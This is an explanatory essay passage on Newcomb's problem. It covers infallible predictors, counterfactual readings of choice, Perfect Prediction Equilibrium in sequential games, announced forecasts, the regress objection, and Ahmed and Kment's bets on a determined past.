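A correct forecast trivially implies that the predicted event happens, but it doesn't follow that the person whose action was predicted had no alternative. If someone truthfully writes in a diary that Ann drank tea at breakfast, then Ann drank tea, but she could have had coffee. The diary would then have been wrong, or its writer would have written something else. The same is true if the entry was written the day before.

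The word "infallible" makes it easier to confuse a predictor that is never wrong with one that could not have been wrong. According to *Two-boxing is irrational*, Gibbard and Harper used the word for a predictor that in fact always predicts correctly. *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* uses it for one that is "certainly actually correct". Neither definition implies that the predictor could not have been wrong. Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, prefer to write that the predictor "has made a prediction", because "has predicted" can suggest that the predicted event must occur.

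By Gauthier's test of what a person can do, the 900 can still take both boxes, however good the predictor's record is.

The case for taking both boxes depends on whether we strike out the two cells in which the forecast and the choice don't match. If we do, the only results left are $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for two, and nobody would take two. If we keep them as possibilities that never come about, taking both boxes still pays $1,000 more whichever forecast was made, and the dominance argument is as good as before.

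A perfect record shows only that these cells stay empty. To rule them out, we need something that makes a mismatch impossible, and it is hard to add that without changing the problem. *Newcomb's problem*, an encyclopedia article, describes a version with a hidden trapdoor, much like the one Viger and colleagues imagine, that removes the million if the player goes for the transparent box. This prevents a mismatch, but only because her choice affects the contents. Maitzen and Wilson report that the philosopher J. L. Mackie went further in 1977, arguing that any conceivable explanation of the predictor's reliability makes the problem incoherent.

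*Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* argues that it is irrational to think infallibility makes a difference, and that people who think so are under a familiar cognitive illusion. This fits the arithmetic, since raising accuracy from 99% to 100% adds only $10,000 to the expected value of one-boxing and takes the same amount from two-boxing. Evidential decision theorists take one box at either accuracy, and causal decision theorists take both. Someone who would take both boxes at 99.9% but only one at 100% must think the last 0.1% changes something, and a perfect record alone doesn't show what that could be.

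### What would the predictor have foreseen?

A woman takes only one box and finds a million dollars in it. Viger and colleagues disagree with two-boxers about how much she would have got by taking both. She would have got $1,001,000 if the prediction is held fixed, but $1,000 if it depends on her choice, because the predictor would have foreseen that she would take both. Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, think that two-boxers assume the prediction is fixed and one-boxers assume it depends on the choice. They consider both sides rational, since each gets the most it can under its own assumption.

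They have in mind a counterfactual dependence, which concerns what would have been true if she had chosen differently. It doesn't require her to cause anything in the past. They treat it as a statistical relation that holds in both directions, regardless of the order of events.

They explain the difference with two standard models of competing firms. In Cournot's model, each firm chooses its output taking its rival's as given. In Stackelberg's, one firm chooses first, knowing that its rival will respond. Two-boxers treat the predictor as a Cournot rival whose move is given, while one-boxers treat it as a Stackelberg rival that responds to their choice, even though the predictor acts before they choose.

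Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, give a similar diagnosis using Bayes nets, which are diagrams of how the probabilities of some events depend on others. They argue that the two recommendations assume different nets connecting the choice and the prediction. An earlier version (2009) adds that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant, and that the paradox would be the same if the "prediction" came after the choice. Causal decision theorists would reject the second claim. If someone fills the box after seeing what the agent chose, the choice causes the contents, so causal decision theorists would take one box too.

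The dispute can also be framed as one about what "if I were to take both boxes" means. Gibbard and Harper read it in a way that rules out inferring a different past from a different choice. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* describes the usual account of this reading, due to Lewis, in which we hold the past fixed and imagine a tiny miracle just before the choice. The prediction then stays fixed too, so even if the predictor is always right, it would have been wrong had the agent chosen differently.

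Ordinary English also allows the other reading. *Two-boxing is irrational* borrows an example about a man obsessed with getting eight hours' sleep, who went to bed at midnight and got up at eight. It sounds true that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, notes that Terence Horgan used a reading of this kind in 1981 to argue for taking one box.

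English allows both readings, so we can't learn from ordinary usage which one to use when deciding. The sleeper example seems to support the causal decision theorist. If the sleeper went to bed at midnight and wakes at six, he can't give himself an earlier bedtime by getting up. A one-boxer can answer that the sleeper knows when he went to bed, whereas Newcomb's agent doesn't know what the predictor foresaw. But someone who takes one box even when both are transparent can't give that answer, because the agent can then see from the boxes what the predictor foresaw.

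### Outcomes that survive being foreseen

Fourny and colleagues turn the one-boxer's assumption into a method for solving games. The players, Peter and Mary, move in turn and see every earlier move. Each believes that the other has foreseen what she or he will do, and would have foreseen any other choice too. An outcome can then be the solution only if players who foresaw it would still play their way to it. The method works forwards from the first move:

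1. Take the player whose turn it is. Strike out an outcome if this player could switch to another branch in which every remaining outcome is better for him or her.
2. Repeat this until all the remaining outcomes lie in one branch. The player takes that branch.
3. Do the same at the next move, ignoring whatever has already gone.

The last outcome left is the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium.

One of their examples resembles the story of Hume's farmers. Peter can refuse to deal with Mary or cooperate first. If he cooperates, Mary can cooperate in return or defect.

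| | Peter gets | Mary gets |
|---|---|---|
| Peter refuses | 0 | 0 |
| Peter cooperates, Mary cooperates | 1 | 1 |
| Peter cooperates, Mary defects | −1 | 2 |

Suppose they foresee that Peter will cooperate and Mary will defect. Peter would get −1, so he would refuse and get 0, and what they foresaw would not happen. This rules out that outcome. Peter is left with a choice between 0 and 1, so he cooperates. Mary has only one outcome left, so she cooperates too.

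Backward induction starts from Mary's move. She would take 2 rather than 1, so Peter refuses and both get 0.

Fourny and colleagues prove that a game has exactly one Perfect Prediction Equilibrium if it is finite, the players see all earlier moves, nothing depends on chance, and no player is indifferent between two outcomes. They also prove that no other outcome is better for both players.

To see why, call the equilibrium E and suppose that some outcome X were better for both players. At some point the method eliminated X because every outcome left in another branch was better than X for the player whose turn it was. If E was in that branch, E is better than X for that player, which contradicts the supposition. If E was not in that branch, the method would have eliminated E too, since E is even worse than X for that player, so E could not be the equilibrium.

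But a player can do worse under this method than under backward induction. In the Γ-game, another of the paper's examples, Peter gets 3 and Mary gets at least 2, while backward induction would give him 4 and her 1. At his last move, Peter could take an outcome worth 5 to him, but the method has already eliminated it because Mary would have chosen a different branch if she had foreseen it.

In the game with the table above, Peter never refuses, yet Mary's defection disappears from the list only because he could refuse. Some readers may find this paradoxical, but Fourny and colleagues answer that the reasoning works like any proof by contradiction. If her defection were foreseen, Peter would refuse and it would not happen, so it is not foreseen. This doesn't imply that he actually refuses.

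The method treats Mary's power to defect differently. When her turn comes, Peter has already cooperated, and nothing prevents her from taking 2. Fourny and colleagues say that she forbids herself to take it. She reasons that if she were to defect, Peter would have foreseen it and refused, so she would not be making this move. A causal decision theorist will answer that she is making the move, so she knows that Peter didn't refuse. Mary is like the hitchhiker who has already arrived in the city. The proofs show where players will end up if they already believe that earlier moves depend on their own, but not that Mary should cooperate. Spohn's dependency equilibria also let one player's act vary with the other's, but he doesn't rule out outcomes by asking who would have prevented them.

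Backward induction also has difficulty with moves that nobody makes. In the Take-or-Leave game, a referee puts dollars on a table one at a time, and two players take turns either taking the pot or leaving it to grow. Backward induction implies that the first player takes the first dollar. This result depends on what rational players would do with ten dollars on the table, a point they would never reach. Robert Aumann proved that common knowledge of rationality leads to backward induction, and Robert Stalnaker denied it. Joseph Halpern traced their disagreement to different interpretations of the statement that a player would be rational if she were to reach a certain point. Fourny and colleagues avoid the question by assuming nothing about moves off the path the players take. In their version of the game, the players leave the pot until the end, and Peter gets 5 instead of 1.

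### Telling the agent what she will do

Suppose the predictor announces its forecast before the agent chooses. Whether it can be right depends on how she responds to announcements.

| Her rule | When is the announcement correct? |
|---|---|
| Take one box, whatever it says | When it says "one" |
| Take both boxes, whatever it says | When it says "both" |
| Do what it says | Always |
| Do the opposite of what it says | Never |

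If a predictor tells an agent its forecast and she follows the rule in the last row, the forecast can't be right. Cavalcanti points out that this doesn't require any mysterious free will, since a simple deterministic program could follow the rule. He concludes that in Newcomb's problem the prediction must stay hidden from the agent, although other people may know it. The predictor could write down a correct forecast and seal it in an envelope, as long as the agent doesn't read it.

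In the version with two transparent boxes described earlier, the predictor forecasts only whether the agent would leave the $1,000 if she saw the million, so an empty box doesn't show what she is predicted to do when she sees it empty. An agent who always does the opposite of what she thinks was predicted would take both boxes if she saw the million, so the predictor leaves the second box empty. She reads this as a forecast that she will take both, so she takes only the empty box and gets nothing. The predictor was still right about what she would have done on seeing the million.

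Peter and Mary also know in advance what they will do. This causes no trouble because they care only about their payoffs, and the method leaves an outcome that neither wants to prevent. If Mary enjoyed proving forecasts wrong, her payoffs would have to include that pleasure.

Cavalcanti also discusses a case from George Schlesinger, in which a well-wisher can see inside the opaque box and advises the agent. The well-wisher knows more than she does and would always advise her to take both boxes, which can be taken as an argument for doing so. Cavalcanti replies that the advice would be the same whether the box was full or empty, so she learns nothing from it about the prediction. That is true, but the two-boxer's point is that the agent already knows, without hearing the advice, what a better-informed friend would want her to do.

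An agent may also work out for herself what she is going to do. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show that this can be a problem even in a choice as easy as a program's choice between taking $5 and taking $10. If the program knows that it will take the $10, the probability of its taking the $5 is zero, so calculating what to expect given that it takes the $5 would mean dividing by zero.

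Another program searches for a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 if it doesn't. With enough time to search, it always takes the $5. If it could prove the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing", it would take the $5 and not the $10. The statement would then be true, because in formal logic an "if" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. Since a proof of the statement would make it true, the program can prove it by Löb's theorem, which also lets two copies of DupocBot cooperate. The program rejects the $10 because anything follows logically from the false supposition that it takes the $10. A useful theory of choice has to suppose that the agent takes the $10 without using the fact that she won't.

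### A description that never ends

Maitzen and Wilson think that nobody can understand Newcomb's problem, however reliable the predictor is. They start with an agent who faces the two boxes and has no belief about a prediction. She should obviously take both, so this isn't Newcomb's problem. For it to be Newcomb's problem, she must also believe that the contents depend on a prediction of how many boxes she will take.

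We have to specify the circumstances in which the chooser will take the boxes. In those circumstances, she must believe that the contents depend on a prediction of how many boxes she will take. But then we have to specify the circumstances in which she is predicted to take them, and these must include the same belief. Maitzen and Wilson conclude that the description would have to be infinitely long. They don't accept "in these circumstances" as an answer, because those are the circumstances we were trying to describe.

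One objection is that the story doesn't need a prediction, because the agent only has to think that the million is likely if she takes one box and unlikely if she takes both. One reply is that these conditional probabilities are undefined unless she gives some probability to taking one box. A rational agent would do that only if she already accepted those conditional probabilities, so another regress begins.

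Burgess, in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, defends the problem against this and related attacks. "In these circumstances" also seems a better answer than Maitzen and Wilson allow. A predictor can forecast what a particular woman will do in a particular room at noon on Friday, and she can believe that it has done so. Neither needs a complete description of what she will believe at noon. A poker player can know that her opponent is guessing what she will do without listing everything each believes about the other. The reply about probabilities shows that some of the agent's beliefs depend on one another, but she could still hold them all at once. Maitzen and Wilson also accept that their reasoning makes the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma incomprehensible, which many readers will take as a sign that the reasoning is wrong.

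### Betting on a determined past

Arif Ahmed has devised bets in which, unlike in the cases so far, a mismatch between forecast and choice is inconceivable. Kment discusses one where a woman must raise her arm or keep it down. She is certain of determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens. Her winnings depend on whether yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws ensure that she keeps her arm down.

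| | They ensure that it stays down | They don't |
|---|---|---|
| She raises her arm | $10 | −$1 |
| She keeps it down | $1 | −$10 |

Here the past and the laws act as a predictor that could not be wrong. She can't win $10, because she would have to raise her arm when the past and the laws ensure that it stays down, which is a contradiction. She can't lose $10 either, because determinism implies that if she keeps her arm down, the past and the laws ensured it. So she will lose $1 if she raises her arm and win $1 if she doesn't. Ahmed and Kment both think she should keep it down.

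Causal decision theory, on the usual reading of "if I were to", recommends raising her arm. Let x be her confidence that the past and the laws ensure that her arm stays down. She has no influence on this, so raising her arm is worth 10x − (1 − x) = 11x − 1, and keeping it down is worth x − 10(1 − x) = 11x − 10. By this calculation, raising it is worth $9 more whatever x is, although she is certain to lose a dollar if she does. The calculation goes wrong because the theory evaluates an act she won't do by keeping the past as it was and allowing a small violation of the laws. It therefore gives weight to a $10 prize that she could win only if the actual laws failed.

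Some philosophers would keep the laws fixed and let the imagined past differ slightly. Kment shows that this gives the right answer here but the wrong one in a similar bet on what the laws imply about yesterday's actual state, so the causal theorist loses one bet or the other.

His own proposal is to hold fixed everything that the agent's decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws. She should evaluate each act by assuming that it is compatible with all of these facts. If the facts determine what she does, then supposing that she raises her arm means supposing that they determined that she would raise it. In that case, she should reason as an evidential decision theorist would. If the facts leave both acts open, she can compare the acts against the same past, as causal decision theorists do. If she is unsure, she should average the two assessments, with weights that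 depend on her beliefs about whether her act is determined.

Kment concludes that an agent in Newcomb's problem should take one box if she is certain that the past and the laws determine her choice, and both if she is certain that they don't. This holds even if the predictor is only 99% accurate. On his view, a perfect record matters only as evidence that something outside her influence already settles what she will do. He must therefore restrict the dominance principle that two-boxers rely on.

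A small doubt could be enough to change the advice. With a 99% accurate predictor, the evidential assessment favours one box by $979,000, and the causal assessment favours two by $1,000. If the evidential assessment gets the same weight for both options, one-boxing scores higher when that weight is above one in 980. Few people could be that sure determinism is false, so Kment's theory may rarely recommend two-boxing in practice. It also implies that two people with the same money at stake and the same evidence about the predictor could rationally choose differently because they disagree about physics. Kment takes no position on whether determinism would make them less free.
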